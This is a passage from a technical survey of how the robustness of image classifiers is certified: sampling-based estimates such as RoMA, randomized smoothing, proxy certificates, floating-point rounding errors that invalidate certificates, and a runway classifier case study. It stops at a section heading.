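Aviation regulators ask for failure rates around 10^-9 per hour, and confirming such a rate by counting errors would take billions of error-free samples. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) instead extrapolates from a sample of about 1,000 perturbed copies of an image, recording the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label on each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, RoMA uses their mean and standard deviation to estimate how often a value will exceed a chosen level, even if no sampled value did. If the values aren't normally distributed, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which raises them to a suitable power to make their distribution closer to normal. If the transformed values still fail a statistical test for normality, RoMA returns no result.

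Levy and Katz tested RoMA on VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images had normally distributed values before RoMA transformed them, but with the transformation RoMA returned a result for 90%. The estimated error rate was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks, which suggests that an average over all classes can hide large differences between them.

RoMA counts a wrong label as an error only if its confidence exceeds a chosen level, here 60%, on the grounds that a safety-critical system would warn its operator at lower confidence. This threshold strongly affects the score in RoMA's worked example, where the wrong-label confidence has a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. RoMA gives the image a robustness score of about 96%, yet roughly half of the perturbed copies change label, because a wrong label with more than half of the confidence must be the predicted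 label.

Levy and Katz argue that the normality test makes the extrapolated scores sound, but passing it shows only that 1,000 samples did not clearly depart from a normal curve. Those samples contain almost no information about events with a probability of one in a billion, where the true distribution may differ from the curve.

### Rare-event simulation

Importance splitting, also called multi-level splitting, needs no fitted curve. In the two-input network at ε = 0.76, the verifier could keep the 10% of points with the lowest margins, then the lowest 10% of those. About 22% of the remaining points have label B, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.0022. To refill the sample after each stage, the verifier copies the surviving points and moves them by small random steps, rejecting any step that raises the margin above the current level.

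*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) compared plain random sampling with splitting on 500 properties of a small collision-detection network, of which 172 could be violated. Plain sampling, with ten billion draws per property, found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found a violation for each of them, typically in about three seconds.

Tit and colleagues reduced the number of queries further with a version called Last Particle. It keeps as few as two points, repeatedly discards the one with the highest margin, and replaces it with a moved copy of another. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so testing for a probability of 10^-30 takes about twice as many steps as testing for 10^-15. With plain sampling, testing for the smaller probability would take 10^15 times as many draws as testing for the larger one.

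They also tested the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks with a pass level of 10^-50. It passed all 107 cases in which a complete verifier had proved the property, but also nine of the 112 in which the verifier had found a violation. The method's statistical guarantee assumes that each replacement sample is drawn independently, which a limited number of random steps only approximates. The steps also move toward lower margins, so they may never reach a small region of errors surrounded by high margins.

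| Method | Access | Assumption besides random sampling | Largest test | Queries per image in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROVERO | Labels | None | VGG, Inception and similar networks on ImageNet | About 645,000 to 664,000 for three of them |
| DeepPAC | Scores | None for the guarantee, but a nearly linear margin for a useful result | ResNet50 on ImageNet | 121,600 |
| RoMA | Scores | Normal distribution, including its far tail | VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 1,000 |
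| Last Particle | Scores | Replacement points close to independent | ResNet50 on ImageNet | About 1,200 to 1,500 |

### Work since 2025

These methods all date from 2021 or earlier, and some of their successors use the weights again. *BaB-prob* (2025) applies branch and bound to the probability of an error under Gaussian noise. It reports answers that matched the ground truth on two toy networks, while two older probabilistic verifiers left some cases undecided. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions, concentrates its samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and combines the regions into a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026)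 takes a black-box approach and bounds the average squared error of a network's output under noise instead of counting changed labels.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want regulators to use RoMA. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, and a developer would have to show that the system's failure probability stays below that limit. RoMA evaluates one image at a time, so an extension called gRoMA runs it on random images from a category and averages the results. For an emergency-braking camera, Levy and Perl would also test glare, scratches and sensor noise separately and weight each by how often it occurs.

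Their target for that camera is 10^-9, and they propose calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality. For an error margin of 10^-9 and 99% confidence, that requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images per second. As evidence of RoMA's accuracy, Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact counts on small networks, in which its estimates were off by less than 1%. That accuracy is encouraging for failure rates of a few percent but far too coarse to check a rate of 10^-9. The braking example contains no measurements, so it illustrates the procedure without testing it.

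### Natural noise and deliberate attacks

Supporters of probabilistic robustness think worst-case guarantees are the wrong measure for many systems. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* gives the example of a self-driving car, whose manufacturer must decide whether it is safe enough to sell even though a perfectly robust network is almost certainly unattainable. Worst-case verification gives the same result, "not robust", whether one perturbation in ten causes an error or one in a trillion. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, likewise argue that adversarial measures are unsuitable where disturbances arise by chance. Levy and Katz add that aircraft systems, which operate at large scale for years, are more likely to meet random disturbances than crafted ones.

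Critics of random sampling object that attackers don't choose points at random. In the 3,072-value example, an attacker succeeds every time on a classifier that would pass any feasible sampling test. Most supporters of sampling accept this. *A Statistical Approach* concedes that its method may miss the counterexamples that matter against an effective adversary, and Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their certificate. Baluta and colleagues, however, defend density for security work, partly because attacks keep changing and density doesn't depend on any particular attack. That makes density convenient for comparing networks, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do.

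The disagreement is therefore mostly about which threat a system faces. Wang, Ai and colleagues separate the two threats by distinguishing adversarial robustness from corruption robustness, following the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2. The hospital in the earlier example could use sampling to check whether scanner noise often changes a diagnosis, but it would learn almost nothing about whether someone could change a diagnosis by altering scans on purpose.

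Even when disturbances are accidental, the result depends on sampling the right ones. Levy and Katz cite scratched lenses and faulty transmissions as motivation for RoMA, but their experiments draw uniform noise from an L∞ ball, which changes every colour value independently by a small amount. A scratch changes only a line of neighbouring pixels, but by a large amount. Uniform noise will practically never produce a scratch, so a bound of 0.00046 under uniform noise doesn't rule out an error on every scratched picture.

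## How does randomized smoothing certify a model without looking inside it?

Randomized smoothing certifies a model by replacing the original, called the base classifier, with a smoothed classifier that works by vote. The user adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise shifts each colour value independently by a Gaussian random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is defined as returning the label that would win over infinitely many copies. If one label wins by a large enough majority, no small change to the picture can alter the result. The proof needs only the labels and assumes nothing about the base classifier.

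Lecuyer and colleagues called the method PixelDP and used it to train the first ImageNet classifier with certificates. Their guarantee understated how robust the smoothed classifier was. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote alone.

### From a majority to a radius

Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns label A on a noisy copy of the input x, and suppose p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns A at every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

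R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.16.

If an attacker moves x a distance r in some direction, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. We know that A had a share p of the old cloud, but not where the other labels lie, so we must assume the worst arrangement. The move makes points in that direction more likely, by a larger factor the further out they lie. The worst base classifier therefore gives A to everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, and another label to everything beyond it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, makes this argument exact.

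For A to have a share p of the old cloud, this boundary must lie at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move it is closer by r, and A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example with p = 0.99, a move of 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the votes, and a move of 1.16 could leave it with only half.

Because a base classifier with this flat boundary is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. A smoothed classifier may be far more robust than its certificate shows. Cohen and colleagues construct one that gives the same label everywhere but has a certified radius arbitrarily close to zero.

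The theorem can also be read as a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of Euclidean distance. The radius is therefore a kind of margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, as in the certificates for networks with a built-in bound. Here the verifier doesn't have to trust a supplier for the constant, because it depends only on the noise level σ.

### Why the limits on queries still hold

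Smoothing makes a narrow bump in the base classifier almost irrelevant, because few noisy copies land on it, though neither smoothing nor any number of queries can rule out such a bump. The bump added earlier to the two-input network was zero outside a square with sides of 0.1. With σ = 0.5, fewer than 0.7% of the noisy copies of any input fall inside that square, so the bump can't change more than that share of the votes.

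The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, which can disagree with the base classifier. At (1, 0) with σ = 0.5, the two-input network labels about 95.9% of noisy copies as A, which gives a certified radius of 0.87. The network's own safe radius there is only 0.75. The network labels the nearest adversarial example, (0.25, 0), as B, but the smoothed classifier labels it as A.

A user who wants the guarantee must therefore control how predictions are made. The hospital in the earlier example could send many noisy copies of each scan to the supplier's service and use the most common label as the diagnosis. The certificate would then cover that diagnosis, even though the hospital never sees the weights. It would not cover the answer a clinic gets by sending one clean scan to the same service.

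The noise must also be unpredictable. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the attacker may know the weights and the clean picture, but not the noise drawn for the next vote. An attacker who could predict the noise might find a picture for which that particular noise produces a misleading vote count.

### Counting the votes

The true value of p is unknown, so the verifier estimates it. In the procedure that Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY, the verifier first classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. It then classifies 100,000 new copies and computes a lower confidence bound on that label's true share. It uses new copies because the label was chosen for leading in the first sample, so its share there may be higher than its true share. If the bound is above one half, the verifier uses it in place of p in the formula, and otherwise it abstains.

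A lower bound of 0.99 requires about 99.1% of the 100,000 votes. Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. With a failure probability α of 0.001 and n unanimous votes, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. This cap applies even to a base classifier that gives every possible picture the same label. More queries raise the cap slowly, from 3.2σ with 10,000 copies to about 4.35σ with a million.

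The failure probability of 0.001 applies to each certificate, so if the verifier certifies 10,000 images, up to ten of the certificates could be false on average. Lowering α reduces this risk and shrinks the certified radius only slightly. With α at one in a million, 100,000 unanimous votes still give a radius of 3.6σ.

Returning a label without a radius takes fewer copies. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify an image, but only 0.15 seconds to predict its label from 100 copies. Their prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call. With σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

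An attacker can exploit these abstentions by moving a picture to just inside its certified radius, where the vote may be close to a tie. The same class would still win over infinitely many noisy copies, but a finite sample may no longer be enough to identify it, so the attacker can prevent an answer without causing a wrong one.

### Teaching the base classifier to see through noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the base classifier classifies noisy images correctly. In a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical Euclidean length of about 28, more than fifty times the length of a 0.5 perturbation. An ordinary classifier, trained without such noise, often mislabels these images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

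Denoised smoothing avoids this retraining. It puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem applies to the two together as one base classifier, so the certificate stays valid even if the denoiser works badly. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues credit this idea to Salman and colleagues, and the version that uses a diffusion model as the denoiser to Carlini and colleagues.

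A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many steps, and it has learned to estimate the noise at every level. Carlini and colleagues choose the step whose noise level matches σ, then subtract all the estimated noise at once. Running the remaining steps one by one would take longer and let errors accumulate.

The denoised image still differs from the original. In tests on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that this difference grew with σ, so the classifier received images increasingly unlike its training data. To address this, they search for noise that the denoiser handles badly and train the classifier on the resulting images. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

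Diffusion front ends raised certified accuracy well above its 2019 level. The tables show L2 results at a failure probability of 0.001. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured the diffusion results and those of their own method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. The radius 0 column shows ordinary accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors.

| CIFAR-10 | σ | Copies | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
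| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25 | 100,000 | 77% | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 100,000 | 66% | 43% | 32% | 14% |
| Diffusion front end | 0.25 | 10,000 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% |
| Diffusion front end | 0.5 | 10,000 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| Dual smoothing | 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 10,000 | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% |

| ImageNet | σ | Copies | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
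|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 100,000 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| Diffusion front end | 0.5 | 10,000 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion front end | 1 | 10,000 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing | 0.5 or 1 | 10,000 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, no vote can certify more than about 0.8.

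At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the diffusion front end certifies 52.4% of images, while LipNeXt, a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, certifies 22.4%. However, LipNeXt needs only one run of the network per image and has no statistical failure probability. Smoothing results vary between set-ups. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports 51.6% at a radius of 0.5 for a similar diffusion pipeline with the same σ and number of copies, well below the 64.4% in the table.

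Dual smoothing chooses the noise level σ separately for each picture. A small σ gives high accuracy at small radii, and a larger σ is needed for large ones, but the best value differs from picture to picture. Sun and colleagues therefore train a second smoothed model to choose σ. The choice must not change when an attacker alters the picture slightly, so they certify it too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and they add the two failure probabilities. Certifying a picture took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

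Choosing σ in this way beat an earlier adaptive method at most radii, but it did not always beat a well-chosen fixed σ. On ImageNet, the diffusion front end with σ = 0.5 had higher certified accuracy than dual smoothing at every radius in the table up to 1.5. Dual smoothing's advantage is that one system works at both small and large radii, which suits a user who doesn't know in advance which radius matters.

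*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It treats the network as linear near each picture and calculates how the noise spreads through it. At an L1 radius of 3 on CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 29.2% for the best sampling method it tested. Such a large gain calls for caution because real networks are nonlinear, and these radii, unlike those from counting votes, depend on how well the linear approximation matches the network.

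### Lost accuracy and weak L∞ guarantees

Noise hides detail that the classifier needs. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that BEiT, the ImageNet classifier used for the diffusion results, is 88.6% accurate without smoothing. In the table, its accuracy falls to 74.4% with σ = 0.5 and 56.0% with σ = 1.

The two-input network shows how this happens. It labels (0, 0) B, but inputs just over 0.25 to the right get the label A. With σ = 0.5, about 55% of noisy copies of (0, 0) are still labelled B, which supports a radius of only 0.06. With σ = 1, the share falls to about 40%, so the extra noise changes the smoothed classifier's label to A instead of making B more robust.

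Smoothing with Gaussian noise also gives weak guarantees against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. If the verifier has only the vote, the set of changes it can certify as safe is exactly an L2 ball. The largest L∞ ball inside an L2 ball of radius r has radius r/√d, where d is the number of colour values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an L∞ radius of only 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, an L2 radius of 1 guarantees about two-thirds of a step.

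On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball needs a radius of about 1.74 to contain the standard L∞ ball of radius 8/255. Sun and colleagues' method certified 8.8% of images at an L2 radius of 1.75. The network with a built-in Lipschitz bound mentioned earlier certified 40.39% directly at the L∞ radius of 8/255, so smoothing is a poor choice against L∞ attacks of this size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify regions of other shapes, including one that uses different amounts of noise in different directions.

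Cohen and colleagues point out that a picture with twice the height and width can tolerate twice the noise, because averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise. The L2 radius then doubles, but so does √d, so the L∞ radius stays the same instead of shrinking. This works when the larger picture shows the same content and the classifier can use the averaged version.

### Proxy certificates

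Brau and colleagues see the amount of computation the smoothed classifier needs as a serious obstacle to using it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes running the full certificate on only a few hundred pictures and using a test that needs much less computation, called a proxy, for the rest. The proxy test adds noise to a picture once and accepts the prediction if the model's score for the predicted label is above a threshold. The proxy therefore needs scores as well as labels.

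To set the threshold, the user collects 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures typical of those the system will receive and runs the full certificate on each. The user then picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves pictures that fail the full certificate.

"Rarely" must mean a lower rate than the final target, because an attacker's change may raise the chance of approval. For a target of 5%, the smoothing theorem gives this lower rate as Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 1.6% at a radius of r = 0.25 with σ = 0.5. If the threshold meets this rate, on average at most 5% of future inputs will have their label changed by an attacker and still be approved.

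This guarantee is weaker than a certificate for each picture. An ordinary smoothing certificate fails with probability at most α on any picture. The proxy's 5% is an average over pictures, noise and the choice of calibration pictures, so the rate can be much higher for some kinds of picture. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, about 12% of the proxy's approvals for cats and deer were false, compared with 3.8% for ships.

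The savings are large at small radii. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, with σ = 0.5. The full certificate uses 2,000 noisy copies, including 50 to choose the label, which the proxy also needs. In fallback mode, the full certificate runs whenever the proxy rejects a picture.

| Method | Share of pictures approved | Runs of the model per picture |
|---|---|---|
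| Full smoothing certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy with fallback | 72.4% | 829 on average |

The fallback approves slightly more pictures than the full certificate because some of its approvals are false. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, below the permitted 5%. If we count the proxy's approvals as certificates, certified accuracy fell from 56.1% with the full certificate to 48.5% with the proxy alone.

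The proxy is much less useful at larger radii. At 0.5, 28.0% of pictures were both correct and approved, compared with 47.6% for the full certificate. At 0.75, the basic proxy approved nothing, because the formula's permitted rate on the calibration pictures falls to about 0.08%, and establishing a rate that low would take about 1,200 pictures. A version that draws 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration picture still worked at 0.75 on a vision transformer, with 35.1% of pictures correct and approved, compared with 48.2% for the full certificate.

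*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* suggests using proxies for monitoring, for auditing large datasets and for deciding when to run the compute-intensive certificate. The average holds only if the clean pictures come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An attacker who can choose which pictures to submit, as well as how to alter them, could concentrate on the kinds that the proxy handles worst. Even without an attacker, the hospital would face a similar problem if it began to receive scans from a new machine, and it would have to recalibrate the proxy.

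## Does a certificate hold for the system that runs?

Most certificates apply to a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. A deployed network therefore computes a slightly different function, which can depend on the processor, the software library and even how many images it handles at once. A verifier may have every weight but no information about these details. Rounding affects randomized smoothing less, because the method counts the answers of the program that actually runs and its theorem holds for any base classifier. But the noise a computer generates is only approximately Gaussian.

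### How rounding changes a label

Neural network software usually stores numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number in this format. The number 2^24, or 16,777,216, fits exactly, but the next one that fits is 16,777,218. If we add 1 to 2^24, the result rounds back to 2^24 and the 1 is lost. The order of a sum therefore matters:

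(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

The 64-bit format has the same problem at 2^53, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces and add them in parallel, so the order of addition can vary between machines or between runs.

Rounding errors in a trained network are usually tiny, but they can change the label where the margin is close to zero. In exact arithmetic, the two-input network is robust at (1, 0) for every ε below 0.75. Let ε be 0.75 − 2^−25. The square then includes the point with x1 = 0.25 + 2^−25 and x2 = 0.25, where the exact margin is 2^−24 and the label is A. In 32-bit arithmetic, x1 + x2 rounds to 0.5. Adding x1 − x2, which is 2^−25, still gives 0.5, so the computed margin is 0 and the label is B. A certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic therefore doesn't hold for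 this program. A program that computed A's score as 2·x1, which is equal in exact arithmetic at this point, would return A.

### False certificates on real software

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this happens with image classifiers too. They darkened test images until MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, could only just certify them. They then searched for adversarial examples on five PyTorch implementations of the same network. Using 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found adversarial examples in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd, a fast but less precise convolution method, failed on 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images, while the most reliable method failed on six. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds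 left a margin for numerical error.

Jia and Rinard reject adding such a buffer on purpose, for example by verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. They argue that nothing limits how far wrong an unsound verifier can be, and that someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger.

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network could produce. They tested eight verifiers on networks designed to behave differently depending on how they were run. One network, run on a graphics processor, labelled 0.11% of test images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. Every verifier missed the planted behaviour in at least two of the networks it was given. Because the networks were built to fool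 verifiers, the result doesn't show how often ordinary certificates fail. It matters most to buyers who rely on a verifier to screen models from suppliers they don't trust.

### What the repairs cost

Interval bounds cover the program's output if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the program. Szász and colleagues proved that this guarantee is lost when the order is unknown or can vary. Sorting the numbers first doesn't restore it, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Users of such a verifier would have to fix every detail of the environment the network runs in, which may mean giving up faster ways of running it.

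Jia and Rinard discuss three other repairs. The first is to use exact fractions throughout, but this is slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of supported. The second is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This takes less computation but has to match the way the program calculates, so switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip could invalidate the result. The third is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that the program can round away any numerical differences. This gives up ordinary real-valued weights, and there is less research on how to train and verify such networks.

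Another approach removes the gap between formula and program by verifying the program code itself, with its actual number formats and order of operations. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers returned a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so for now the approach works only on very small pieces.

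### A certifier with its own proof

Errors in the verifier program can also produce false certificates. For example, a Lipschitz certificate is too large if its sensitivity bound is too small. The bound usually comes from each layer's operator norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) point out that power iteration, a common way to estimate this norm, approaches it from below, so it can make a certifier unsound.

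A matrix that doubles a vector's first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has norm 2. Power iteration estimates the norm by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose, then measuring how much the matrix stretches the result. Starting from (1, 1), the estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, which are all too low. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate is 1 at every step. A certifier that stopped at 1.58 would report a radius about 26% too large.

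Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and takes further roots to undo the multiplications. For the same matrix, its successive estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Stopping early weakens the certificates, but they remain valid.

Tobler and colleagues also found two programming errors in the certifier released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* and reported them to its developers. One error caused the certifier to compute a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58 for an MNIST network that had no robust training. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified as robust.

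They wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether a program meets its specification for every possible input. The specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the stated radius has a different label. The proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices. On MNIST at an L2 radius of 0.3, the proved certifier accepted 95.74% of test images, and the earlier one accepted 95.76%.

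Proving the program correct made it slower and less general. It calculates with exact fractions and took hours to prepare its bounds for a CIFAR-10 network. It accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Its CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, while the best system without such a proof reached 78.1%.

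### Lipschitz certificates for a network that rounds

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network itself computes in exact arithmetic. Lipschitz bounds are loose, but not always by enough to cover the network's rounding errors. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from the proved certifier on all three networks examined. On the networks as trained, these false certificates had radii of at most about 0.000002. A search at the usual radii, with pixels restricted to the 256 levels of an image file, found none. After Murray altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, the same search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST and 370, or 7.9%, on CIFAR-10.

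A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant L of the exact margin and subtracts the possible rounding errors separately. If g is the margin that the program computes, the certificate requires

g − L·ε − E1 − E2 > 0.

E1 bounds the rounding error at the image, so g − E1 is a lower bound on the exact margin there. Subtracting L·ε gives a lower bound on the exact margin throughout the ball, and E2 bounds the rounding error at any other input in it. For the two-input network at (1, 0), if E1 and E2 were both 0.01, the certified radius would fall from 0.75 to 0.74. The error bounds hold for any order of addition within a layer, so the verifier doesn't need to know the order. They assume standard rounding after every operation, which some accelerator chips don't follow.

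The table shows certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. EMNIST-Balanced is a set of handwritten letters and digits, and Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The results in the last column use a 64-bit run of the same network to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

| Data | L2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, with measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
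| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most certificates because the bounds on rounding error grow with the norm of the input vector, which for these images averages about 207 times the certified radius. Network size matters less, since a handwriting classifier with the same architecture lost under one percentage point. Accounting for rounding error removed no certificates from any of the networks in 64-bit arithmetic, but the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

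GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, kept only 7.3% of its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it had to cover 32-bit rounding, while Murray's method with measurement kept 76.6%. Murray's method computes the norms in 64-bit arithmetic with tracked errors, which cut preparation for CIFAR-10 from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. Murray developed the theory with AI tools and checked it in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates has no such proof.

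### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also makes some counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier editions of the verification competition allowed a counterexample to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample that was valid only with the tolerance.

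Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the perturbation set. The organizers run the network on that input, using an ordinary processor and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the computed outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If they violate it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but the other tools lose no points.

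This makes the results reproducible but ties them to one program. If ONNX Runtime computed the earlier example in the order given, it would return a margin of 0 where the exact margin is positive, and a tool with a correct proof about the exact network would lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues accept that such borderline cases may depend on numerical details. Proofs of robustness get no comparable check yet, but Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 had at least one result counted as incorrect, although this includes missing counterexamples.

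### Noise, brightness and contrast on a runway

A certificate that covers every rounding error still applies only to its perturbation set. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual norm ball with changes that an aircraft's camera might meet. The network it studies, an Airbus prototype not intended for real use, classifies images taken around a taxiing aircraft as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. It has about 8,000 ReLUs, takes 32 by 32 pixel greyscale images and labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly.

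An L∞ ball represented the noise. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel. The network received this amount through an extra input neuron and added it to each pixel, so a standard verifier only had to consider one number. A contrast change moves all pixels towards or away from a fixed grey level by the same factor. Verifying it works in a similar way but needs a separate network for each image.

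The contrast tests cover all 1,145 correctly labelled images. The other tests cover 1,097, because the verifier ran out of time on the rest, even with up to 80 hours per image.

| Change | Largest size | Proved robust | Counterexample | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |
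| Contrast | 90% | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The noise ball of radius 0.1 contains every brightness change of up to 0.1. The verifier proved robustness for 14 images against the full noise ball and for 1,073 against the brightness changes alone. The classifier would seem extremely fragile from the noise result alone and nearly always stable from the brightness result alone. Real pictures can vary in both ways at once. When noise of up to 0.05 was combined with brightness changes of up to 0.5, the verifier proved robustness for only 52 images.

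Elboher and colleagues find the brightness and contrast results somewhat reassuring, because weather and light are hard to predict, whereas better cameras and noise reduction can remove some noise. But the counterexamples to noise robustness are worst-case patterns that random sensor noise would rarely produce. The brightness result covers only a uniform change, not a shadow across half the picture. The classifier takes images shrunk from 224 by 224 pixels, so the proofs cover changes to the small image, not to the original.

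### Does certified robustness make a model secure?

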